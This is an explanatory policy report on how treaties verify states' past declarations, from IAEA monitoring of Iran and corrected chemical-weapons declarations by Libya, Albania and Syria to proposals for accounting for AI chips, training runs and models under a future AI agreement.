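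The five-year rule could not help here, because a state keeps safeguards records only for the places and material it has declared. If Iran never declared a site, the IAEA had no accounting ledger or operating log to ask for. It could only ask Iran where the material had come from and judge the answers. Even at a declared plant, operators could lawfully have thrown away the logs of any work that had ended more than five years before inspectors asked for them. Losing those logs could hurt an innocent state, since an old logbook might be the only evidence that could clear it.

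### After the bombing

Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board's finding, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its verification work when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran declared that agreement over on 20 November. War broke out again on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear facilities.

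This loss was more serious than the one in 2022. The cameras had covered centrifuge parts and other items outside ordinary safeguards, but inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants and check the uranium. Since June 2025 they have been unable to keep track of the uranium either. The IAEA had calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent used in bombs, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). In November 2026 Grossi said that the agency had been unable to follow Iran's stocks at the attacked sites for about 18 months, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

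The IAEA therefore has a good starting figure for its material balance but no ending figure. Some of the 440 kilograms may lie under rubble, some may have escaped as gas or dust, and Iran may have moved some before or after the attacks. Inspectors would need to reach the sites to measure any of these amounts. The IAEA reported in November that it could not conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material. This does not mean that Iran has diverted any, just as a gap in Iraq's accounts did not mean that Iraq had kept its weapons.

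Iran blames the attackers for the loss of monitoring. Reza Najafi, its ambassador to the IAEA, argued that holding Iran responsible reverses cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). He is right about June 2025, since the bombing stopped the inspections, and the IAEA calls the situation unprecedented. A government that expects more air strikes also has an obvious reason not to tell anyone where its remaining uranium is.

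The attacks are not the only cause, because Iran ended the extra inspections in February 2021 and had the cameras taken down in June 2022, three years before the bombing. It declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 but, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), still has not let inspectors see it. Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power station in September 2026, so some inspections are possible in wartime. That same month the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

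Gharibabadi, now a deputy foreign minister, said in November that inspectors would not return to the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met. Meanwhile, the five-year retention period continues. Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent on 17 April 2021, so if its agreement follows the model, it has been free to discard the earliest logs of that work since April 2026. It must keep any surviving logs from the last weeks before the bombing until June 2030.

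## What has made governments correct a false declaration?

Some governments have eventually admitted things they first left out of their declarations, though Iran's dispute with the IAEA over undeclared nuclear material is still unresolved. The table lists the main corrections, including those of Albania and Libya, and the cause that best explains each.

| Correction | What the government had left out | Main cause | Delay |
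|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1992 | The Soviet germ weapons programme | Change of government | About 17 years after joining the treaty |
| Libya, 2011 | Mustard gas and chemical shells | Change of government | More than 7 years |
| Syria, 2026 | Munitions, a factory and two stores | Change of government | More than 12 years |
| Iraq, July 1995 | Bulk production of germ weapon agents | Inspectors' work on imports | 4 years |
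| Syria, 2014–24 | Parts of its chemical programme, in 20 amendments | Inspectors' work | Up to 11 years |
| Iraq, August 1995 | Germ weapons it had filled and deployed | A defector | 4 years |
| South Africa, 1993 | Six dismantled nuclear bombs, which it said it had no duty to declare | The president's decision | 17 months |
| Albania, 2003 | About 16 tonnes of chemical agent | Its own search, by its account | Nearly 6 years |

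A new government can declare hidden weapons without incriminating itself, and it may gain from exposing its predecessor. A change of government helps less when the old institutions survive. President Yeltsin admitted the Soviet germ weapons programme, but according to the US government, Russia's declarations have continued to leave out the defence ministry's sites.

Defectors can reveal a great deal, but inspectorates cannot plan on them. In Iraq, inspectors' work on growth medium forced the government's first admission about its germ programme a month before Hussein Kamel defected. Coe and Vaynman (2019) therefore give the inspectors too little credit when they write in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the hidden parts of Iraq's programmes came to light only after his "chance defection".

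No correction in the table was caused mainly by foreign intelligence. A state accused on the basis of secret sources can simply deny the accusation. When an American official told a 2003 conference that Iran was stockpiling chemical weapons, Iran's delegate called the claim "baseless allegations", according to Boyd's *Albania Has Chemical Arms; CWC Review Conference Meets*. Intelligence is more useful for directing inspectors to a site, though they may still miss its significance, as they did at South Africa's test site.

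A government that wants relief from sanctions has a reason to appear honest, but it may do so without being honest. Iraq wanted sanctions lifted and kept filing new disclosures, but it mostly admitted what inspectors could already prove. Syria's former government lost its vote at the OPCW in 2021 and still did not meet the conditions for getting it back.

### Libya's two declarations

Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up all its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. It had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it had no earlier chemical declaration to correct. It filed its first on 5 March 2004. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, Libya said it had made about 23 tonnes of mustard gas at Rabta, south of Tripoli, between 1980 and 1990.

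Libya declared a total of 25 tonnes of mustard gas, 1,400 tonnes of ingredients, more than 3,500 empty aerial bombs and three factories (OPCW, 2011). It destroyed the bombs soon after joining the treaty. It razed one factory and converted the other two to make medicines, and the OPCW kept inspecting them. A 2004 Arms Control Association article called Libya's change of course "exactly what the treaty's architects hoped would occur".

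Libya had destroyed a little over half of its declared mustard gas when the plant broke down in February 2011, at about the time the uprising against Muammar Gaddafi began. On 1 November the new authorities told the OPCW that they had found more weapons. Inspectors returned that week, at the new government's invitation, and confirmed that nobody had removed any of the declared stock during the war. Libya formally declared the new finds on 28 November.

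OPCW (2012) describes a second visit in January, when inspectors verified some mustard gas and, at Libya's request, examined munitions that Libya was unsure about, mainly artillery shells. The inspectors ruled that these were chemical weapons and that Libya had to declare them. The newly declared items were by then in the same desert depot as the old stock, but they had probably come from elsewhere, since NTI's *Libya Chemical Overview* reports that the new authorities found two sites Gaddafi had kept hidden.

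Published accounts conflict on whether the shells were full. An OPCW spokesman said in January 2012 that they were "not loaded with agents", according to CBS News' *Qaddafi had undeclared chemical weapon stockpile*. But the OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Category 1 Chemical Weapons* (2014) announced that Libya had destroyed the last of the mustard gas "filled in artillery projectiles and aerial bombs". Inspectors may have opened more of the munitions after the first visit, or the spokesman may have been describing only some of them.

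The difference matters because the amount of hidden agent was small. Arms Control Association's *Libya Finishes Destroying Mustard Agent* says the new declaration brought the total to 26.3 tonnes, so Gaddafi's government had left out only one or two tonnes, about 5 percent of the total. But if the later account is right, it had declared liquid in tanks and empty bombs, and kept back the only weapons it could have fired at short notice.

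The OPCW had inspected Libya for seven years without finding these weapons, because everything at the declared sites was in order.

The new government may also have exposed a second state. US officials suspected Iran of supplying Libya with chemical artillery shells, an allegation that an Iranian official called "fabricated", according to Arms Control Association's *OPCW Prepares for More Libya Inspections*. Even if Iran did supply shells, the Convention may not have required it to declare them, because a shipment of empty shells would have fallen below the one-tonne threshold for declaring past transfers.

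### Albania's forgotten canisters

Albania ratified the Convention in 1994 and, as a founding member, owed its declaration in May 1997. It did not tell other members that it had chemical weapons until March 2003. According to the Arms Control Association, the government said it had found them while searching for weapons that the former communist government had hidden. Albania was thought to have imported them in the 1980s, and photographs showed Chinese labels on some of the canisters.

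The Institute for War and Peace Reporting's *Field of Deadly Chemicals Alarms Albanians* describes about 600 canisters in a field some 40 kilometres from Albania's capital. They held about 16 tonnes of chemicals, or 27 kilograms each. A new government could plausibly lose track of containers that small if a secretive predecessor had hidden them.

The innocent explanation depends on the government's own account of its search. Officials may instead have known about the canisters for years and declared them only when it became politically useful, and an outsider could not tell which from the dates alone. The late declaration is not known to have harmed anyone's security, and OPCW's *Albania the First Country to Destroy All Its Chemical Weapons* confirms that Albania had destroyed all 16,678 kilograms by July 2007.

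Honesty also had drawbacks. Arms Control Wonk (2013), a blog on arms control, uses Albania to argue that states that cooperate are often left with a mess and sometimes regret cooperating. Albania's canisters had already worried local environmentalists.

### Amendments as an incentive

Under the Convention, a state that finds more weapons is expected to file a new declaration. When Libya did so, the main consequence was that it had to submit a plan and a completion date for destroying the additional items. Limiting the consequences in this way makes it easier for officials to be honest, because they would be tempted to hide newly found weapons if a late declaration were punished like deliberate concealment.

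Syria's new government also received money. The UK Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reported that Britain had donated £3.85 million to the OPCW's Syria fund since Assad's fall, with another £7 million available for destruction work led by Syria. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, Britain also welcomed the return of Syria's voting rights.

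But a dishonest government can hide weapons and amend its declaration only if inspectors find them. Suppose a state hides ten stores of weapons, and inspectors have a 10 percent chance of finding each one in any year. After ten years they will probably have found six or seven. If the only penalty is having to declare and destroy each store they find, the state has lost nothing by hiding them, because it still has three or four and would have had to destroy all ten at the start if it had declared them.

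The order of events helps to distinguish honest corrections from continued concealment. Libya reported its find before inspectors had asked about it. Syria's former government amended its declaration over ten years, as inspectors uncovered gaps. Timing is not proof, because inspectors' questions can also prompt an honest ministry to search its archives. But a long series of amendments that never goes beyond what inspectors already know is much harder to explain as honest error.

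### The inspection nobody has requested

Under Article IX of the Convention, members can test a suspected false declaration without waiting for a government to fall. A member can first ask the Executive Council for clarification. If it still has doubts after 60 days, it can request a special session of the Conference, according to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. It can also request a challenge inspection, which can cover undeclared as well as declared sites.

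The accused state may not refuse the inspection. The Council can stop it only if three-quarters of its members, at least 31 of 41, vote to do so within 12 hours because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention.

Even so, no member had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2021, according to *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bertha, 2021). Governments were still choosing other routes in November 2026, when Britain accused Russia of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine. Britain called for the OPCW to identify those responsible but did not mention a challenge inspection.

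The reasons offered for this mostly concern what the accuser could lose. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, lists politics, the need to protect intelligence sources, and fear that the accused will demand an inspection in return. Accusers can also hold private talks, which the United States said in 2003 it had used extensively with other members.

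An inspection might also find nothing, because it can last no more than 84 hours, three and a half days, unless the accused state agrees to extend it. Suppose a government is 80 percent sure that a site is in breach, and a team has a 40 percent chance of finding proof in that time if it is right. The chance of success is 0.8 × 0.4, or 32 percent. In the other 68 percent of cases the team finds no proof, and the accused state will claim that the inspection has cleared it. That claim would be weak:

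(0.8 × 0.6) ÷ (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2) = 0.71

The chance of a breach would have fallen only from 80 to 71 percent, but the accuser would have used up its best tool and looked foolish.

Bertha adds that each year without a request raises expectations for the first one, which would make a failed inspection more damaging. This explains well why the habit persists, but it can't explain how it began.

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection after the Douma attack in April 2018 instead of launching air strikes. A request would at least have broken the habit of not using these inspections, but it might not have produced a true declaration, since Syria had by then spent four years giving inspectors incomplete answers.

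### When inspections reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman explain more broadly why governments resist being checked. An inspection that shows whether a state is cheating may also show an enemy where its defences are weak or where its leader sleeps. Inspectors must therefore see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the enemy would gain more by attacking than by keeping the agreement.

Leaving out the discount that their model applies to future gains, a state will not cheat if:

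[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt. S is the benefit of the agreement that a cheat would lose, G is what it gains if it succeeds, and k is the cost of trying. If λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, the chance of detection has to be at least 22 percent. If the weapon is twice as valuable, so that G = 80, it has to be at least 67 percent. If any access giving more than a 50 percent chance of detection would also let an enemy plan a successful attack, an agreement is possible when G = 40 but not when G = 80.

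Their main example is Iraq. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, and his palaces were large enough to conceal banned work. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, but by the late 1990s Iraq had almost none.

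This explains the quarrels over palaces well, but not the false declarations of 1991, when Iraq did have missiles and germ weapons to hide. It also does not explain why officials seized the air force's list of bombs dropped in the 1980s, which would have been little use to anyone planning a coup. Old production figures generally reveal less about a state's present defences than a tour of its bases does. The argument therefore explains refusals of access better than false accounts of the past, although inspectors need access to test those accounts.

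Coe and Vaynman's theory fits Libya and Syria after their governments fell, because the new rulers had few secrets of their own at the old sites. A simpler explanation, that the new rulers did not want the weapons and were not to blame for them, fits equally well. South Africa also had little to fear when it opened its plant records, because it had already dismantled its bombs. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* argues that political upheaval makes rivals more willing to accept intrusive monitoring, because they become less sure of each other's intentions. It is about why states sign agreements, so the corrections in the table support it indirectly at most.

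Coe and Vaynman accept that a neutral inspectorate should in principle ease the problem by reporting only whether a state has complied, but they point out that states must trust it to keep the rest secret. Trial inspections at British government sites were encouraging, and Tucker's workshop report records the lesson that "no building is so sensitive that some form of access cannot be provided". But Britain was opening its own buildings voluntarily, whereas Saddam had reason to think that information from inspectors would reach people who were trying to kill him.

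### False declarations that nobody has exposed

The table contains only false or incomplete declarations that somebody exposed, so it is a poor guide to how often declarations are false. It also distorts the comparison of what causes corrections. Imagine that 20 states have filed false declarations. Four of their governments fall, and all four successors correct the record, while inspectors expose three of the other 16. A table of these cases would have seven rows, four of them changes of government, and would omit the other 13 false declarations. It would also omit corrections made in private talks.

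If Gaddafi had stayed in power, Libya would probably still look like a model case. Governments usually fall for reasons unrelated to their chemical declarations, so each fall provides a rough check on what the old government declared. In both Libya and Syria, the successor found undeclared chemical weapons. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, and dictatorships that end in civil war are not typical members of the Convention. But the two cases suggest that years of clean inspections at declared sites are weak evidence that a dictatorship has declared everything.

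Accusations alone cannot establish which uncorrected declarations are false. In 2003 the United States said that more than a dozen countries, including some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, had chemical weapons or were pursuing them. It was making similar claims about Iraq at the time, but searchers found no stockpile there after the government fell.

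## What could an AI agreement ask states and developers to declare about the past?

No treaty yet requires a state to account for its past AI work. The nearest equivalents of past weapons production are the chips a country has acquired, the data centres that housed them, the large training runs it has carried out, and the models those runs produced. In training, a developer adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of calculations it took.

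| Item | Record that normally exists | Who holds it | Second source for an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Invoices and serial numbers | The buyer | The books of chip makers and server firms |
| Data centres | Permits, power contracts, equipment lists | The operator and local authorities | Satellite images of the larger sites |
| Large training runs | Code, data, settings, perhaps some intermediate copies of the weights | The developer | A cloud company's records, if the developer rented the chips; former staff |
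| Models | The final weights | The developer, and anyone else with a copy | None, unless the developer published the weights |

### Chips and the buildings that hold them

Chips are the easiest item to declare and check, because few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of eight proposed AI agreements, TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the advanced processors, only three firms make the fast memory they need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors can therefore check a buyer's records against its supplier's. UN inspectors could account for nearly all of Iraq's imported missiles because suppliers' records were available in the same way.

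*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would use those books. Its draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work on AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The paper suggests collecting several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server assemblers. Domestic authorities would see all the records, and foreign inspectors could check samples.

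Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million more went to China, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and owners that Epoch could not identify. Those 3.4 million chips would fill more than 30 data centres of 100,000 chips each, though they aren't necessarily hidden.

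A sales record lists the first buyer, who may have resold the chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia, into China. Sales records are also less useful when the buyer and seller answer to the same government. China has begun to make its own AI chips, and American inspectors would have little reason to treat a Chinese manufacturer's books as independent. Chinese inspectors might have the same doubt about Nvidia's books, although they could compare them with those of TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips.

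The account also has to cover chips that no longer work. Because nobody had watched, Iraq could claim to have destroyed missiles, and a company could similarly claim that 5,000 missing chips had burned out. Under the draft treaty, broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. That rule can't help with chips that a company threw away before the agreement, so the first declaration would need some allowance for them.

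Data centres leave different traces, such as building permits, power lines and rooftop cooling equipment. Satellites reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch located sites holding only 15 percent of the world's frontier chips, but it was looking for large sites it could confirm from public sources. Scher and colleagues expect that 10,000 chips in one place would be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

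A useful declaration would give the date each site opened, the number and type of chips in it over time, and where they went when it closed. A list of buildings would not be enough, since an old satellite image may show that a data centre stood on a site in 2024, but not which chips were inside or what they were doing. From the chip records, inspectors could work out how much computing the site could have done, just as they can compare a chemical factory's yearly capacity with its declared output.

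### Training runs and models

The developer holds almost all the evidence of a finished training run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calls the full record a training transcript. It contains the training data in the order used, the settings, the initial random seed, and copies of the weights saved during the run. Each copy may take up terabytes, so a company with no duty to keep them has a good reason to delete them.

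If a developer rented its chips, the cloud company will have a second record, because it has to bill for them and commonly collects some information about its customers' work. No such record exists for a developer that owns its data centres. Outsiders can estimate training compute when a company publishes enough detail, but Scher and colleagues found confident estimates for only some well-known models.

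People are the other source, and inspectors could interview many of them, since Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at only around 5,000. Their draft offers protection and asylum to anyone who reports a false declaration, and the EU's AI Act already extends EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Interviews would have the same weaknesses as in Iraq if the government chose who was interviewed or sat in the room.

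Models are the hardest item to account for because they are files. Production limits how many shells a country can have, but one training run can supply any number of copies of a model. If a country trains ten models, deletes seven and shows inspectors the other three, the totals match even if an engineer copied the seven onto drives before the deletion. Shavit concedes that once someone has trained a forbidden model, others can copy it undetectably and run it on consumer hardware.

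Destroying a model in front of inspectors therefore proves less than destroying a missile did, because the inspectors would know only that one copy was gone. A state's declaration of the models it has made could still be useful, because an unlisted model that turned up later would be evidence that the declaration was false.

### Why the past is harder to read than with weapons

Unlike a chemical weapons factory, an AI chip has many uses. The same chip can train a model one week, answer customers' questions the next and then run a climate simulation. The chlorine cylinder at a Syrian waterworks posed a similar problem, but here it affects every chip in the declaration. Shavit knows of no straightforward way for a chip to detect whether it is training a model or doing some other heavy calculation, and would exempt some chips from his scheme until someone finds one.

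Finished runs also leave very little physical evidence, unlike some weapons production. Plutonium can be dated by the americium that builds up in it, and Iraq's soil still held traces of VX years after the dumping. A chip's memory holds nothing from one job once a developer loads the next, and the heat from the run dissipates. An inspector could tell from the electricity bill that the chips were busy, but not what they did.

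According to Shavit, a model's weights are the nearly unique result of one particular sequence of data and settings. But an inspector cannot work backwards from the weights to the data. The developer has to supply the training transcript first, and the inspector can then test whether it would have led to those weights.

The amount of compute that is dangerous also falls over time, whereas a bomb needs about as much plutonium now as it did in 1960. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year, as developers find better methods. A gap in the accounts that was harmless when the parties signed could matter three years later, because the same unaccounted-for chips could by then train a much better model.

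### A worked balance for 100,000 chips

A material balance can still work for compute, because chips can do only so many calculations in a year. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors test the register, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. In the terms of a material balance:

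compute the chips could have done = declared training + answering users + other work + idle and wasted time + unexplained remainder

Suppose a company had 100,000 chips for a full year, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Suppose also that delays, repairs and waiting for data reduced their output to 35 percent of the maximum.

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 31.5 million seconds × 0.35 = 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP

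The American plutonium account left 2.5 percent of the material unexplained. The same share of this company's compute is 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the unexplained compute would be enough to train nine such models. A set of 2,500 chips could do that much work in a year, completing one such training run about every 40 days.

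The 2.5 percent comes from a different kind of bookkeeping, so the example does not predict the size of the gap in a real AI account. Chips can be counted and don't stick to pipes, and computers can log their own work, so a careful operator might do much better. If the gap consists of a few idle minutes on each chip between jobs, nobody could have used it for a 40-day training run. Inspectors would worry far more if the same 2,500 chips had no entries for six weeks.

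The assumption about real output matters more than the 2.5 percent. Scher and colleagues use 50 percent in their calculations and call it realistic but optimistic. If the company reported 35 percent and actually achieved 50, it would have hidden 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 17 times the gap in the example and enough for more than 150 training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's. Number precision matters too, because an H100 can do about twice as many calculations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A declaration of chips alone therefore gives inspectors little more than an upper limit. To get a closer estimate, they need records of how busy the chips were, kept by someone other than the person who declared the total.

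How accurate the account must be depends on the size of the run the parties want to rule out. The table uses the same assumptions, and its last column treats all 20.2 million frontier chips as if they were H100s.

| Hidden run to rule out | Accuracy needed for one site of 100,000 chips | Accuracy needed for the world's chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 part in 1,100 | 1 part in 220,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 part in 110 | 1 part in 22,000 |
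| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 part in 11 | 1 part in 2,200 |

An auditor would have needed accuracy of about one part in 14,000 to find one bomb's worth of plutonium in the American account. Checking a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP against the whole world's compute would take less accuracy than that, but checking a limit of 10²⁴ would take far more. An agreement with a low limit would have to account for compute site by site, because a single world total would be useless for checking it.

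### Choosing a start date

The draft by Scher and colleagues does not require any account of past training. It would ban new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Owners could keep using these models, but further training on any model that predates the agreement could not exceed 10²³ FLOP.

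This is a sensible way to treat models whose weights are already public, since no one can recall them. But it also gives every developer a reason to train as much as possible before the agreement takes effect. In the year before that date, the company in the worked example could do the equivalent of 1,100 runs at the size the draft would ban, and keep all the results. The Soviet Union did much the same in the months before the CFE treaty, when it moved tanks beyond the Urals.

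An agreement could choose an earlier date instead, and each choice has a cost.

| Possible start date | What it would bring in | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The day the agreement takes effect | Only later runs | Developers rush to finish first |
| The day the talks begin | Most of the rush | Governments see talks coming and can start sooner |
| October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of powerful chips to China | Purchases made since smuggling became worthwhile | Chinese owners of smuggled chips would have to expose their suppliers |
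| 1 January 2020 | Every run from about the size of GPT-3 upwards | Few developers had any reason to keep full records |

GPT-3, the OpenAI language model published in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, less than a third of the draft's limit.

No single start date would work well for chips, models and training runs. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years, so a register of chips need not go back much further than that. Models need no start date, because any model an owner still has counts as a current holding, however old it is. The date is harder to choose for training runs. A date a year or two before the talks would cover much of the rush before an agreement, and it would be recent enough for engineers to find their files and remember what they did.

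The threshold could also rise with a run's age. If methods improve threefold each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today produces roughly what 3 × 10²⁴ did a year ago and 2.7 × 10²⁵ did three years ago. An agreement could ask for recent runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and triple the threshold for each earlier year. Developers would have fewer old runs to reconstruct, and inspectors would spend their time on the ones that still matter. However, methods sometimes improve in sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. A FLOP threshold would miss a small old run that tested a better method, even though that run might matter more than a large one that used an ordinary method.

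Any threshold also gives states and developers a reason to split their activity into parts that fall below it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can avoid declaring a transfer by sending less than a tonne a year. A developer could do the same by reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights that the last one produced. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random numbers that a known formula generates from a short seed, so that inspectors could check the starting point later. That works only for runs that begin after the rule exists. For older runs, developers could be asked to declare all the compute that went into a model, including the compute used to train any models it was built from.

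Because the draft treats old and new models differently, a state could also secretly train a model after the agreement took effect and, if caught, claim to have had it for years. The draft requires no list of old models that could disprove this. States could provide such a list without revealing the models themselves by handing over a hash of every large model they have. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes completely if anyone alters the file. Nobody can calculate the hash of a model that does not exist yet, so a model missing from the list could not pass for an old one. A state could still keep an old model secret by leaving it off the list, but it could never use that model openly without explaining where it came from.

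### What published proposals would have developers record

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a register of where chips are, five include reports on how owners use them, and only four include technical proof of how a developer trained a model. The comparison has no category for accounts of training runs that ended before the agreement, so it provides no evidence that the drafters made such accounts a priority.

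Shavit gave the most detailed early plan for recording what chips do. It would work in four steps:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip pauses it and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory to storage that the owner controls.
2. The chip calculates a hash of that copy and either keeps it or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
3. The developer keeps a training transcript for every run.
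4. A group of governments maintains a directory of who owns each chip, using the identity number burned into it.

Copies of the weights have to be made at random moments, because an owner who knew the schedule could load false weights just before each one. When inspectors find a hash on a chip, the owner must produce the matching copy and a training transcript that would lead to it. Inspectors can then rerun short stretches of the training to check whether the transcript is genuine.

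In Shavit's example, each chip saves a copy about once every ten days. Inspectors who examined about 3,000 chips a year, out of a stock of 100,000, would have a 90 percent chance of catching a run the size of PaLM, a Google model that took 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. To have the same chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3, they would have to examine about 24,000 chips a year, because fewer chips would save a copy during a smaller run.

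This arrangement is better than the one for Iran's camera recordings because the owner keeps the copy and inspectors can access the hash. An owner who deletes the copy destroys the evidence but can't hide that it existed. The scheme would give an agreement only a short history, though, because it aims to detect forbidden runs from the past few months, and developers would store transcripts only until inspectors had examined them. It also records nothing until the software is in place. Many of the chips sold before 2023 lack the security features it needs, and adding them may be impossible.

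The transcripts are the weakest part of Shavit's proposal. He builds on an earlier technique for showing who trained a model, which researchers have found ways to fool. His version has to withstand a stronger opponent, a state that knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than it spent on the original run. He leaves a secure method as an open problem. Having developers commit to their data and settings before training begins would partly address this, but some kinds of training use data produced during the run.

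Later work has tried to make the record more complete or harder to fake. Scher and Thiergart describe a proposal called FlexHEG, in which a secure processor sits beside the AI chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such methods, the processor could record how much compute a run used and which data went into it. It could also support a claim that certain calculations never took place, which a state accused of a secret run would most want to prove.

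*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes keeping the record at the edge of the data centre instead of on the chip. Equipment there hashes and timestamps all traffic in and out. If inspectors later ask, the operator has to show that its declared work matches that traffic. This avoids having to trust the chips, and it covers everything the data centre does, whereas Shavit's copies are samples. The method is not meant to find data centres that a state never declared.

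The prototype *AIBoMGen* (2026) shows what a routine record might look like. It issues a signed list of the data, settings and results of each training run, with hashes that reveal later changes. It handles only simple tasks with images and tables of data, far short of the training runs an agreement would cover. A similar tool for full-scale runs would give a developer a dated document to present years later, so it would not have to rely on engineers' memories.

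The draft by Scher and colleagues relies more on inspectors than on chips. Each state would have 120 days to submit a register of every group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s, listing locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days. Developers would report runs above 10²² FLOP before starting them and give inspectors supervised access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve each run in writing.

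The 16-chip limit fits the limits on training. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so people with small unregistered groups of chips could do little harm, at least with the methods of 2025. The limit also makes the register very demanding. Under the proposal, all groups of more than 10,000 chips are expected to be registered on the first day and those of more than 1,000 within ten days, but the smallest could take two years. The proposal acknowledges that a slower schedule would give states more chances to hide chips.

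The register would become a history of the chips as updates accumulated. After three years it would hold about a dozen dated lists of the same chips, and inspectors could follow any serial number from one list to the next. Training records would be less certain to survive. Inspectors may ask for copies of a model during and after a run, but they may not take storage devices or data off the site, so the code and data would stay with the developer. The draft does not say how long the developer must keep them.

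## How could an AI agreement have past records kept, checked and corrected?

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does not require accounts of earlier training or set a period for keeping files. Seven rules from older agreements could fill these gaps, but each has failed somewhere, so an AI agreement would have to change them.

### The first declaration

If inspectors track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, only chips made before the agreement begins can escape tracking. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors would then need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start. This makes the first declaration more important than any later one, and a short deadline for it leaves less time to hide chips.

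The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states 30 days to file their declarations, and the Security Council gave Iraq 15. Iraq and Syria both filed incomplete declarations under these deadlines, so a deadline does not make a government honest. A deadline that is too short also gives an honest government an excuse for mistakes.

An AI agreement could set a separate deadline for each item, because some take much longer to prepare. A company with 20 models of one terabyte each could hash them all in under six hours on a computer that reads a gigabyte per second, so a list of hashes could be due within 30 days. The draft's 120 days seems reasonable for chips. A history of training runs might need a year, because staff would have to search old storage and ask former colleagues. A ban on deleting records should start on the day governments sign. The Chemical Weapons Convention took four years to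 come into force and never required states to keep their old files, so a ministry had years in which it could destroy them.

Some records will already be gone. For weapons transfers between 1946 and 1970, the Convention lets a state declare whatever information survives and explain why it cannot give the rest, but the state needs no evidence for its explanation. A developer may have deleted intermediate copies of a model in 2024 simply to save money. Inspectors can test that explanation, because deleting terabytes of data lowers storage bills and the engineer who did it can usually remember why. An AI agreement could require a declaration of what is missing, who deleted it and when, along with at least one other source on the size of the training run, such as a cloud invoice or an electricity bill. Deleting anything after the agreement is signed would be a breach whatever the reason, because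 otherwise a state could destroy its evidence unobserved, as Iraq did.

### How long to keep records, and who holds a copy

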